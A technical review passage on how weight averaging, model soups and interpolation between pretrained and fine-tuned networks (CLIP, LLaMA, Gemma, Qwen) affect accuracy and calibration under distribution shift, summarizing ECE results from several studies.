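WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is the only combination of network and dataset for which all three studies report ECE. Averaging raised its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points in all three, but ECE rose by 2 points in one study and stayed about the same in the others. WideResNet had the lowest ECE of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 networks in each study. The networks that improved most started with much higher ECE, so averaging may help most when ordinary training has produced severe overconfidence.

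### Training a network for its midpoint

In most weight averaging, the average plays no part in training. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained a whole line of networks in a single run. They started from two sets of random weights, ω₁ and ω₂, and repeated these steps for each batch of training images:

1. Choose a random α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the loss of the network (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.
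3. Update both endpoints to reduce that loss, with an added penalty that keeps them from pointing in similar directions.

The midpoint of the line then serves as the final network. Wortsman and colleagues also used simplexes, which extend the line to three or more endpoints. Compared with ordinary training, the midpoint of a simplex had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 when some training labels were wrong, and the midpoint of a line had lower ECE on ImageNet after 100, 200 and 300 epochs. They report that their method outperforms SWA.

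The training optimized networks along the whole line, including those near its middle, so this result doesn't show that averaging already trained networks would improve calibration. The networks were also trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. On ImageNet images with added snow or altered contrast, the study compares accuracy but not calibration.

### SWA on a fine-tuned language model

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) tested SWA in fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters for the language model LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice questions.

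Without distribution shift, SWA raised accuracy on all four question sets but worsened calibration on three. On OpenBookQA, for example, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.2% and ECE from 9.1% to 14.9%. On the fourth, ARC-Challenge, the single model's ECE varied too much between runs for a useful comparison, but SWA raised log loss from 1.14 to 1.87.

To test the effect of distribution shift, Onal and colleagues took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and gave them science questions from ARC and questions from the law and computer science parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each ensemble in the table has five members.

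| ECE under shift | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU law | MMLU computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 4.9% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 11.4% |
| Ensemble of single models | 4.9% | 11.5% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| SWA | 19.6% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| MultiSWA | 10.2% | 16.8% | 22.3% | 23.3% |
| SWAG | 7.4% | 15.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| MultiSWAG | 3.8% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 15.4% |

SWA more than doubled ECE on all four sets, although it raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. On computer science, the single model was right 42.8% of the time, and its mean confidence was at most 54%. The SWA model was right 46.2% of the time, but its mean confidence was about 82% if it was overconfident in every bin. SWA also worsened the Brier score on this set from 0.69 to 0.88.

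Averaging may not have caused this. For SWA, Onal and colleagues used a constant learning rate, set to half the maximum rate in ordinary fine-tuning, so the models differed in their learning rate schedules as well as in averaging. The sustained high rate could have made the adapters fit the small training set more closely and made every checkpoint more confident. Measuring the calibration of individual checkpoints from the SWA run would help separate the two effects.

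The SWAG results are easier to interpret because SWAG samples around the SWA weights. Averaging the samples' outputs reduced SWA's ECE under shift by 39% to 62%, while accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points, so the improvement must come from lower confidence. SWAG was still worse calibrated than the single model on all four sets.

Seligmann and colleagues also found that SWAG was among the best-calibrated methods for fine-tuned text models under shift, on the tasks where ensembles of separately fine-tuned DistilBERT models had barely helped. The networks that SWAG samples may disagree with each other more than those separately fine-tuned models did.

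### Combining several runs

Ensembling ordinary models did not help Onal and colleagues' language model, but ensembling SWA models reduced their ECE by about a third to a half. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The SWA models must have disagreed more than the ordinary ones. MultiSWAG did better still and had a lower ECE than the single model on three of the four shifted sets.

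*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) compares MultiSWA and MultiSWAG with ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10 images with increasing blur. With only a few training runs, both had lower log loss than ordinary ensembles at every level of blur. Under severe blur, MultiSWAG still had much lower log loss than the other methods even with many runs.

Averaging weights within each run could also make an ensemble across runs less useful. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times and found that pairs of ordinary networks disagreed on 18.8% of test images, compared with 11.7% for pairs of EMA networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figure fell from 29.4% to 15.3%. More consistent answers are useful when a developer replaces one model with another, but an ensemble that averages outputs lowers its confidence when its members disagree, and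 EMA networks disagree less often.

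## How confident are interpolations of pretrained and fine-tuned image classifiers?

Every network in a soup has been fine-tuned, so all of them may be overconfident on shifted data. Weight interpolation instead combines a fine-tuned network with the pretrained one, which is often fairly well calibrated. Interpolation might therefore restore some of the calibration lost in fine-tuning, even if averaging weights does not generally lower confidence.

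Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The table shows its accuracy for a large CLIP network with all layers fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
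| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The interpolated network was more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. Choosing α with hindsight would have raised average accuracy under shift only from 76.9% to 77.4%. The method also helped on the satellite and camera-trap images from WILDS, where zero-shot CLIP was less than 30% accurate.

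Interpolation is less useful when the pretrained network is very weak. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that for CLIP models pretrained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, accuracy rose steadily as the weights moved from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one, so mixing in pretrained weights gave no benefit.

The main WiSE-FT experiments measure accuracy, not calibration. The closest result to a calibration measurement is a comparison of margins (the gap between a network's highest and second-highest logits) when only the final layer is fine-tuned. The zero-shot network had the larger margin on most shifted test sets, while the fine-tuned network had the larger margin on ImageNet. Interpolating only the final layer is the same as averaging logits, so the network with the larger margin tends to determine the prediction. This helps accuracy if each network has larger margins on the data it classifies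 better.

However, the margin alone does not determine the network's confidence. With 1,000 classes, confidence is 2% if the top logit is exactly 3 above each of the others, but 95% if it is 3 above one other logit and far above the rest.

### Fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident under shift

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared confidence with accuracy for a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/16. The zero-shot network was fairly well calibrated. After they fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet, it was highly overconfident under shift. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was 37% but its mean confidence was over 70%. This may not contradict the margin results, which used a different kind of fine-tuning and a different measure of confidence.

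ECE measurements show the same pattern. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) reports that fine-tuning the same type of network raised ECE from 7.6% to 23.4% on ImageNet-A and from 4.5% to 15.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by more than ten points, which improved log loss from 1.49 to 1.13 even though ECE rose from 2.3% to 7.5%.

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern across all five ImageNet shifts. Average ECE rose from 7.4% to 21.9% while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so almost all of the increase in ECE must have come from higher confidence. For a different CLIP network based on ResNet-50, ECE under shift rose from 9.6% to 28.0%, again with little change in accuracy.

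Fine-tuning can worsen CLIP's calibration even when the image network is left unchanged. Prompt tuning, for example, adapts the text that CLIP compares with each image. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that the prompt-tuning method CoOp raised ECE from 4.4% to 12.6% on classes absent from the tuning data, and that anchoring the tuned prompts to the geometry of the pretrained ones lowered it to 4.8%.

Zero-shot models aren't guaranteed to be well calibrated. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models and found that calibration depends on the source and amount of pretraining data. Interpolating towards a badly calibrated pretrained network might not improve calibration.

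### How the overconfident network dominates the average

Lin and colleagues use a simplified model to show why the fine-tuned network's overconfidence matters. The task is to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. Some features, such as the animal's shape, always indicate the right class. Others, such as the background, are spurious. In the training images, dogs are always on a floor, cows on grass and camels on sand, but under shift each spurious feature has probability p of instead taking the value associated with a randomly chosen class.

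Each network has a layer Φ that selects features and a classifier w that turns them into logits:

z = wᵀ(xΦ)

Lin and colleagues call this a bilinear model because it is linear in w and in Φ separately. With unlimited training data and little noise, each selected feature adds one to the logit of the class it indicates.

Suppose the pretrained and fine-tuned networks each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with none in common. A picture of a dog could lead to these votes:

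| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned network | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Both together | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The fine-tuned network gets this picture wrong, but the average gets it right. The average can be right even when both networks are wrong. If one network has two votes for dog and three for cow, and the other has two for dog and three for camel, dog wins with four votes, against three each for cow and camel. Lin and colleagues found many such images in the shifted versions of ImageNet. In simulations of the model with p = 0.9, single networks were right about 87% of the time and their average 97%.

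To represent overconfidence, they multiply both w and Φ in the fine-tuned network by λ, which multiplies its logits by λ². Logits of 2, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 58%. At λ² = 5 they become 10, 5 and 5, and confidence rises to 99% without any change in the answer. When the networks share no features, their weight average is

z(average) = ¼ [z(pretrained) + λ² z(fine-tuned)]

where z(fine-tuned) is the fine-tuned network's logits before scaling. At λ² = 5, the fine-tuned network contributes 10 votes for dog and 15 for cow. Adding the pretrained network's 5 votes for dog gives a tie, 15 to 15. Above λ² = 5, the average makes this mistake even though every feature in the pretrained network points to the right answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, in this example, such an imbalance costs at least 34p³/729 in accuracy, or 3.4 percentage points at p = 0.9.

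The factor of ¼ also makes the weight average less confident than a logit ensemble of the same two networks, which has a factor of ½ and therefore logits twice as large. On an ordinary training image, where both networks have logits of 5, 0 and 0, the ensemble's confidence is 98.7% and the weight average's is 85.9%. But this reduction depends on the networks using different features, because a shared feature contributes equally to both kinds of average.

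A real fine-tuned network keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, so Lin and colleagues also expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights. For an interpolation, this gives approximately

z(α) ≈ z(0) + αL + α²B

Here L is the effect of changing either layer on its own, and B is the extra effect of changing both together. The corresponding logit ensemble is z(0) + αL + αB. At α = ½, the interpolated network keeps a quarter of B and the ensemble keeps half.

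B can be positive or negative, so the interpolation can be less or more confident than the ensemble. The curvature of the logits between two members of a soup can also have either sign.

### Why a temperature cannot simply be applied to one network

In a logit ensemble, a developer can divide the overconfident fine-tuned network's logits by a temperature before averaging. This isn't possible with weight interpolation, which combines the networks before either produces logits. The nearest equivalent is to divide the fine-tuned network's last layer by the temperature before interpolating, but its earlier layers are still averaged unscaled.

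Lin and colleagues therefore argue that rescaling the last layer cannot remove the imbalance. Their simplified model doesn't fully support this, because dividing w by λ² cancels the extra scale exactly if the networks share no features. Real networks mix features across many layers, so their experiment is better evidence. They kept equal shares in the earlier layers and reduced the fine-tuned network's share in the last layer, choosing the best of four shares for each shifted test set. Average accuracy stayed at 63.0%.

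Choosing the temperature is also a problem. After calibration on ImageNet, the fine-tuned network was still over 60% confident on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was below 40%.

### Fine-tuning a less confident network

Their solution, balanced averaging (BANG), uses label smoothing, mixup or both to reduce overconfidence during fine-tuning. They then average the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained weights as usual. The table gives average accuracy on the five shifted test sets, including results for ordinary data augmentation.

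| Change to fine-tuning | Fine-tuned network | Interpolated network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Flipped images | 53.3% | 63.1% |
| Altered colours | 54.2% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6% | 64.9% |

Using both methods raised the interpolated network's accuracy under shift by 1.9 points and left its accuracy on ImageNet itself almost unchanged (81.6% compared with 81.7%). The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, from 52.2% to 58.2%. The amount of label smoothing made little difference.

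Better calibration may not be the whole reason the average improved. Mixup and label smoothing together also made the fine-tuned network 2.8 points more accurate under shift, which could by itself improve the average. Label smoothing alone is a cleaner test because it improved the fine-tuned network about as much as altering colours did (0.5 points compared with 0.4), and altering colours did not reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing improved the average by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for altering colours. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation, though a difference of half a point is small.

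Lin and colleagues ran another control to separate the two causes. They describe it as dividing the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights by various constants, but they actually reduced that network's share of the average, α, choosing the best value from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for each shifted test set. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, more than half of BANG's gain. A smaller α weakens an overconfident network's influence, but it also increases the pretrained network's share, so it changes which features the average uses as well as their scale. Some of the gain may also come simply from choosing α on the test sets.

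More direct evidence comes from images that the pretrained network classified correctly and the fine-tuned one did not. With ordinary fine-tuning, the fine-tuned network's margin for its wrong answer was larger, on average, than the pretrained network's margin for the right one. With BANG, the pretrained network's margin was larger, and averaging the two networks corrected such mistakes on 13.4% of all shifted images, up from 10.6%.

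These experiments suggest that a better-calibrated network makes the average more accurate. Lin and colleagues compare confidence and accuracy only for the separate networks, so the experiments do not show that the average is better calibrated.

### The calibration of the interpolated network

Oh and colleagues measured the ECE of interpolated networks. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and chose the α that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet, without using the shifted test sets.

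| | Accuracy, fine-tuned → interpolated | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% → 82.0% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.7% → 72.7% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 70.1% → 77.2% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.1% → 53.2% | 8.5% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| ObjectNet | 52.6% → 56.8% | 7.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 44.0% → 51.9% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 15.1% |
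| Average of the five shifts | 57.5% → 62.4% | 7.4% | 21.9% | 12.1% |

Interpolation nearly halved the fine-tuned network's ECE under shift, but the interpolated network was still worse calibrated than the zero-shot network on every test set. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points and ECE fell by 9.8. If the fine-tuned network was overconfident in every bin, mean confidence must have fallen by at least 4.9 points, so lower confidence accounts for about half of the improvement or more. The contribution from accuracy varied a lot between test sets. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 6 points, and higher accuracy explains only 1 of them. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so it could explain the whole improvement.

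This is better evidence of lower confidence than there is for most soups. But one of the two networks was much less confident to begin with. Averaging the two networks' probabilities equally would have given a mean confidence of at most 73% under shift, since an ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average. Given its accuracy and ECE, the interpolated network's mean confidence could be as high as 74%. So its lower confidence can be explained without any special effect of averaging weights.

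Oh and colleagues also applied interpolation to networks from three other fine-tuning methods. LP-FT trains a new final layer before fine-tuning the rest. FLYP continues CLIP's training task of matching images with captions, using captions made from the class names. The third, CaRot, is their own. The figures below are for the networks before and after interpolation.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy under shift | ECE under shift | ECE on ImageNet |
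|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% → 62.4% | 21.9% → 12.1% | 8.8% → 7.1% |
| LP-FT | 59.9% → 61.6% | 14.7% → 14.0% | 5.1% → 5.1% |
| FLYP | 59.4% → 63.4% | 18.4% → 15.3% | 6.4% → 7.7% |
| CaRot | 62.6% → 63.8% | 7.9% → 7.9% | 4.7% → 4.3% |

The large drop in ECE occurred only with ordinary fine-tuning. For LP-FT and FLYP, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If these networks were overconfident in every bin both before and after interpolation, their mean confidence under shift rose by about one point, so ECE fell because accuracy increased, not because confidence decreased.

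Oh and colleagues chose a separate α for each method and do not state the values, so the comparison between methods is not exact. The small changes for LP-FT could simply mean that its best α was close to 1.

These results also don't show how ECE changes as α goes from 0 to 1, since they give only the two ends and one point between them. ECE doesn't always rise steadily from the zero-shot network to the fine-tuned one. With FLYP, the interpolated network had a higher ECE on ImageNet (7.7%) than either the fine-tuned network (6.4%) or the zero-shot one (5.7%). Oh and colleagues chose the α with the lowest ImageNet ECE, so every intermediate value they tried must have given an ECE of at least 7.7%.

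Choosing α for accuracy will therefore not necessarily give the best calibration, and choosing it for calibration on ImageNet may not give the best calibration on other images. Tu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning raises calibration error, and that WiSE-FT's calibration recovers when it is combined with temperature scaling.

### Staying close in weights or in outputs

Interpolation moves a network back towards its pretrained weights after fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues tested methods that keep the network close to the pretrained one during fine-tuning, which helps to show whether similar weights are enough to preserve calibration. EMA and L2SP work on the weights, with L2SP penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. Knowledge distillation and CAR-FT instead train the network to keep its outputs close to the zero-shot network's. Nam and colleagues' own method, Lipsum-FT,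 also does this, by penalizing changes in how strongly the network matches images with random text.

The table averages their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

| | Kept close in | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 59.3% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 57.1% | 13.4% |
| L2SP | Weights | 57.3% | 13.1% |
| EMA | Weights | 58.0% | 12.0% |
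| CAR-FT | Outputs | 59.4% | 11.2% |
| Knowledge distillation | Outputs | 59.6% | 7.3% |
| Lipsum-FT | Outputs | 62.7% | 6.4% |

EMA reduced ECE by 1.4 points, and its higher accuracy could account for 0.9 of them. Knowledge distillation reduced ECE by 6.1 points while accuracy rose by only 2.5, so it must have lowered confidence as well. CAR-FT's smaller improvement shows that keeping outputs close to the pretrained model's is not always as effective. A stronger L2SP penalty might have reduced ECE more.

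Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on photographs from another dataset, DomainNet, and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. EMA reduced ECE by 0.8 to 3.3 points on all four, but accuracy rose by more than ECE fell each time. This adds evidence from fine-tuned networks under shift that averaging weights along a training run can improve accuracy without lowering a network's confidence.

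CaRot uses weight averaging in a different way. It keeps an EMA of the network's weights as a "teacher" and trains the network to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. It also adds a constraint that encourages the network to use more varied features. Oh and colleagues motivate this design with an upper bound on calibration error under shift:

error under shift ≤ error on familiar data + d/σ + other terms

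Here d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, after rescaling each feature to a variance of 1. Because of this rescaling, σ cannot exceed 1, so d/σ is at least d, while the error on the left cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore suggests what to try but does not limit the size of the error.

Adding the teacher to FLYP, without the constraint, reduced ECE under shift from 18.4% to 7.7% and raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3%. Most of the drop in ECE must have come from lower confidence. Interpolating the FLYP network with its pretrained weights raised accuracy slightly more, to 63.4%, but reduced ECE only to 15.3%.

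## Does interpolating towards the base model restore a language model's calibration?

Interpolating a fine-tuned language model's weights towards those of its base model can remove more than half of the miscalibration that fine-tuning added. This improves calibration only if the base model was better calibrated, and the interpolated model loses much of the fine-tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

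The base model is pretrained on a huge collection of text. Developers then post-train it, usually by combining fine-tuning on example conversations with reinforcement learning that rewards preferred answers. The result is an instruct model, the kind people use in a chat window. When interpolating between the two, α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the instruct model, as with CLIP in the previous section.

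Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran the main study of calibration along this path, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They interpolated between the base and instruct versions of models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, usually in steps of 0.1. They measured ECE on three benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has exam questions from 14 fields with up to ten answer options.
- GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
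- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 kinds of reasoning problem.

Post-training raised ECE sharply in every model family. On GPQA, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

### From base to instruct on MMLU-Pro

The table gives results for seven models. The last column is the average of the base and instruct ECE, for comparison with the midpoint.

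| Model | Accuracy at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 | ECE, base | ECE, α = 0.5 | ECE, α = 0.9 | ECE, instruct | Mean of base and instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9%, 30.6%, 29.8% | 2.4% | 27.2% | 52.7% | 64.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 44.1%, 39.8% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 43.0% | 53.3% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 51.9%, 47.8% | 3.7% | 21.9% | 34.1% | 47.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7%, 29.0%, 28.1% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 33% | 19% |
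| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1%, 36.4%, 32.8% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 26.7% | 46.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 45.5%, 43.1% | 6.3% | 14.8% | 27.7% | 45.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7%, 36.5%, 37.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 19.1% | 12.5% |

The midpoint has a much lower ECE than the instruct model in all seven cases, and higher accuracy cannot explain most of the difference. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE falls by 26.8 points while accuracy rises by only 4.3. For Llama, accuracy falls slightly, so the whole improvement must come from lower confidence. The evidence for lower confidence was rarely this clear for soups or for averages along one training run.

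The Gemma-3-12B midpoint's confidence is close to the average of the base and instruct models' confidence, which is about what one would expect from mixing a calibrated model with an overconfident one. Its mean confidence was at most 71% (its accuracy plus its ECE). The same limits for the base and instruct models are 45% and 93%, which average 69%. Averaging the two models' predicted probabilities would lower confidence at least as much.

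As in the earlier two-class examples, averaging the logits could leave more of the overconfidence than averaging the probabilities. Suppose one of ten options has a probability of 45% in the base model and 93% in the instruct model, and the other nine share the rest equally. Averaging the logits gives a confidence of 77%, while averaging the probabilities gives 69%. On questions where the base model is less certain, averaging the logits can instead give the lower confidence, so the shape of the ECE curve alone does not show that weight interpolation has a special ability to reduce overconfidence.

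For Qwen and Llama, ECE at the midpoint is well below the average of the two endpoints. Overconfidence therefore appears to fall faster than the instruct model's share of the weights, though much of this difference comes from the last tenth of the path, where ECE jumps.

The choice of interpolation method made little difference. The table uses spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

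θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) θ₀ + sin(αΩ) θ₁] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors. When Ω is small, sin x is almost equal to x, so the formula is almost the same as ordinary weight interpolation. Hu and colleagues also tried DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the changes made in post-training (about 10% in their tests) and enlarges the rest to compensate. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 26.5% with SLERP, 26.6% with straight-line interpolation and 28.2% with DARE-TIES. They tested Llama only with SLERP and DARE-TIES, which gave ECEs of 4.9% and 5.4%.

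### The most accurate mixture is not the best calibrated

Hu and colleagues emphasize mixtures that are more accurate than both the base and the instruct model and better calibrated than the instruct model. On MMLU-Pro, six of the seven midpoints in the table fit this description. The exception is Llama, whose midpoint is less accurate than its instruct model.

On BBH, post-training raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 54.3% to 63.3%, and no mixture of the base and instruct models was more accurate. The midpoint mixture lowered ECE from the instruct model's 32.5% to 14.6%, but it also lowered accuracy to 61.7%.

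Accuracy and calibration are also best at different values of α. Qwen2.5-3B was most accurate on MMLU-Pro at α = 0.9, where its ECE was 26.7%. At α = 0.1, its ECE was 5.2%, but its accuracy was five points lower. A developer who chooses α by accuracy alone could therefore keep most of the overconfidence.

Other evidence confirms that accuracy often peaks partway between the base and instruct models. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) interpolated 18 pairs of base and instruct models and tested them on 21 language tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. For 17 pairs, an interpolated model beat both originals. For the other pair, Mixtral 8x22B, the base model did best. The largest gain over the better original was 2.5 points, for Llama-3-8B at α = 0.5. These results concern accuracy and similar task scores, not calibration.

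The mixtures also did better on SimBench, which tests something different from calibration: how well a model predicts the way groups of people will distribute their answers to a question. Hu and colleagues report a score of 20.4 for the best mixture, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base. Post-trained models tend to put too much probability on one answer, and mixing in base weights seems to reverse some of this.

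### The jump between α = 0.9 and α = 1

ECE rises far more between α = 0.9 and α = 1 than between α = 0.8 and α = 0.9. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, it rises from 5.9% to 6.4% between α = 0.8 and 0.9, then to 19.1% at α = 1. This last step accounts for 89% of the difference in ECE between the midpoint and the instruct model for Llama, 57% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 38% for Gemma-3-12B.

A network's probabilities change continuously with its weights, but they can change steeply. Post-training chose the weights at α = 1, and a small step away from them might disrupt something it had finely adjusted. If so, a small step in the other direction should disrupt it too. Hu and colleagues took that step with Gemma-3-12B by extending the line beyond the instruct model:

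| α | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU-Pro | ECE, BBH | ECE, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 41.9% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.1% | 25.9% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 53.3% | 32.5% | 59.7% |
| 1.1 | 38.4% | 54.8% | 33.9% | 62.2% |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 63.5% |

Accuracy declines smoothly through α = 1, while ECE jumps just before α = 1 on all three benchmarks and then rises slowly. If these models were overconfident in every bin on MMLU-Pro, their mean confidence rose from 84% at α = 0.9 to 93% at α = 1 and then stayed there. This looks more like an abrupt shift in confidence than a narrow optimum in α. A ceiling on confidence could explain the plateau, but not the abrupt rise before it.

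The evaluation set-up could be such a switch. Instruct models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that separates the user's text from the assistant's. Hu and colleagues follow the standard settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, but don't mention chat templates. A merged model either takes its template from one of its parents or has none. If the instruct models saw a template and the interpolated ones did not, the last step would change both the weights and the prompt.

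Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) measured the two effects separately on MMLU, an older exam benchmark with four options per question. They tested each instruct model first with the plain prompt used for the base model, then with its chat template. The table shows results for four of their six models.

| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
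|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |

Averaged over all six models, post-training added 13.1 points to ECE and the template added another 2.7, so post-training is the main cause of the miscalibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the template caused about half of the increase, and the final jump also matters most for this model.

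The template's effect in these MMLU tests is smaller than the 10 to 20 point jumps on MMLU-Pro, but the sizes are not directly comparable because MMLU is easier and has fewer options. The smooth accuracy curve does not rule out a change of prompt either, since adding the template raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average.

Two other sweeps, described below, used the same procedure for every model and showed no jump at the end. They involved different models and much milder fine-tuning, so this is only weak evidence that the set-up caused the jump. Testing Llama at α = 0.95 and 0.99, each with and without the template, would probably show whether the set-up was the cause.

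Comparing the midpoint with α = 0.9 is safer than comparing it with the instruct model, because the midpoint and α = 0.9 are both mixtures. From α = 0.9 to the midpoint, ECE still falls by 16.5 points for Gemma-3-12B (from 43.0% to 26.5%) and by 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1.5 points for Llama. Interpolation clearly reduces overconfidence in the Gemma and Qwen models, but the apparent restoration in Llama could come mostly from a difference in how the instruct model and the mixtures were tested.

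### What the mixture loses

As calibration improves, the model loses some of the abilities that post-training was meant to add. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words. MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection of high-school competition mathematics.

| | IFEval at α = 0.5, 0.9 and 1 | MATH Level 5 at α = 0.5, 0.9 and 1 |
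|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.5%, 76.2%, 77.1% | 43.0%, 55.1%, 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.9%, 77.6%, 80.6% | 52.6%, 63.1%, 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4%, 56.8%, 71.4% | 28.7%, 35.8%, 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7%, 39.2%, 73.0% | 11.5%, 15.3%, 19.9% |

At the midpoint, all four models follow instructions far less reliably. The larger Gemma models lose little of this ability at α = 0.9 but are still badly overconfident. In Hu and colleagues' sweeps, every mixture that scored within five points of its instruct model on IFEval had an ECE of at least 30% on MMLU-Pro.

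Llama's instruction-following score nearly halves with only a tenth of the base weights mixed in. This drop may also depend on the set-up, since a model trained to expect a chat template can perform poorly without one. For Qwen2.5-7B at α = 0.8, the SLERP mixture scored 58% on IFEval and the straight-line mixture 36%, although their accuracy on MMLU-Pro was within 0.2 points and their ECE within 0.6. Such a large gap between nearly identical networks suggests that some IFEval runs used different conditions.

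İrsoy and colleagues found smaller losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges whether another model's answers to open-ended requests are better than a fixed reference model's. For each pair of base and instruct models, they chose the α with the best score on their 21 tasks. The win rates of these mixtures were 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points lower than those of the instruct models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.6 points at α = 0.625. For some larger models, a smaller step away from the instruct weights improved task performance and barely lowered the win rate. Llama-3-70B's task performance rose by 4.9% in relative terms at α = 0.625, while its win rate fell by at most 1% of its original value.

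Hu and colleagues warn that mixing in base weights could also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, because those weights have not been through full safety training. They advise developers to thoroughly test the safety of any mixture they intend to use.

### Could flatness explain the results?

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of instruct models to a rise in confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Another possible explanation, based on the earlier argument about flat solutions, is that mixtures do well because they lie in flatter regions of the loss than either the base or the instruct model.

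The flatness explanation fits the curves poorly. If flatness improved both accuracy and calibration, and was greatest partway along the path, both should be best there. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy peaks partway for the Gemma and Qwen models, but ECE is lowest at the base model and rises all the way to the instruct model. Flatness might explain the accuracy peak, but the rise in confidence is enough to explain the calibration results, because the interpolated model keeps part of that rise.

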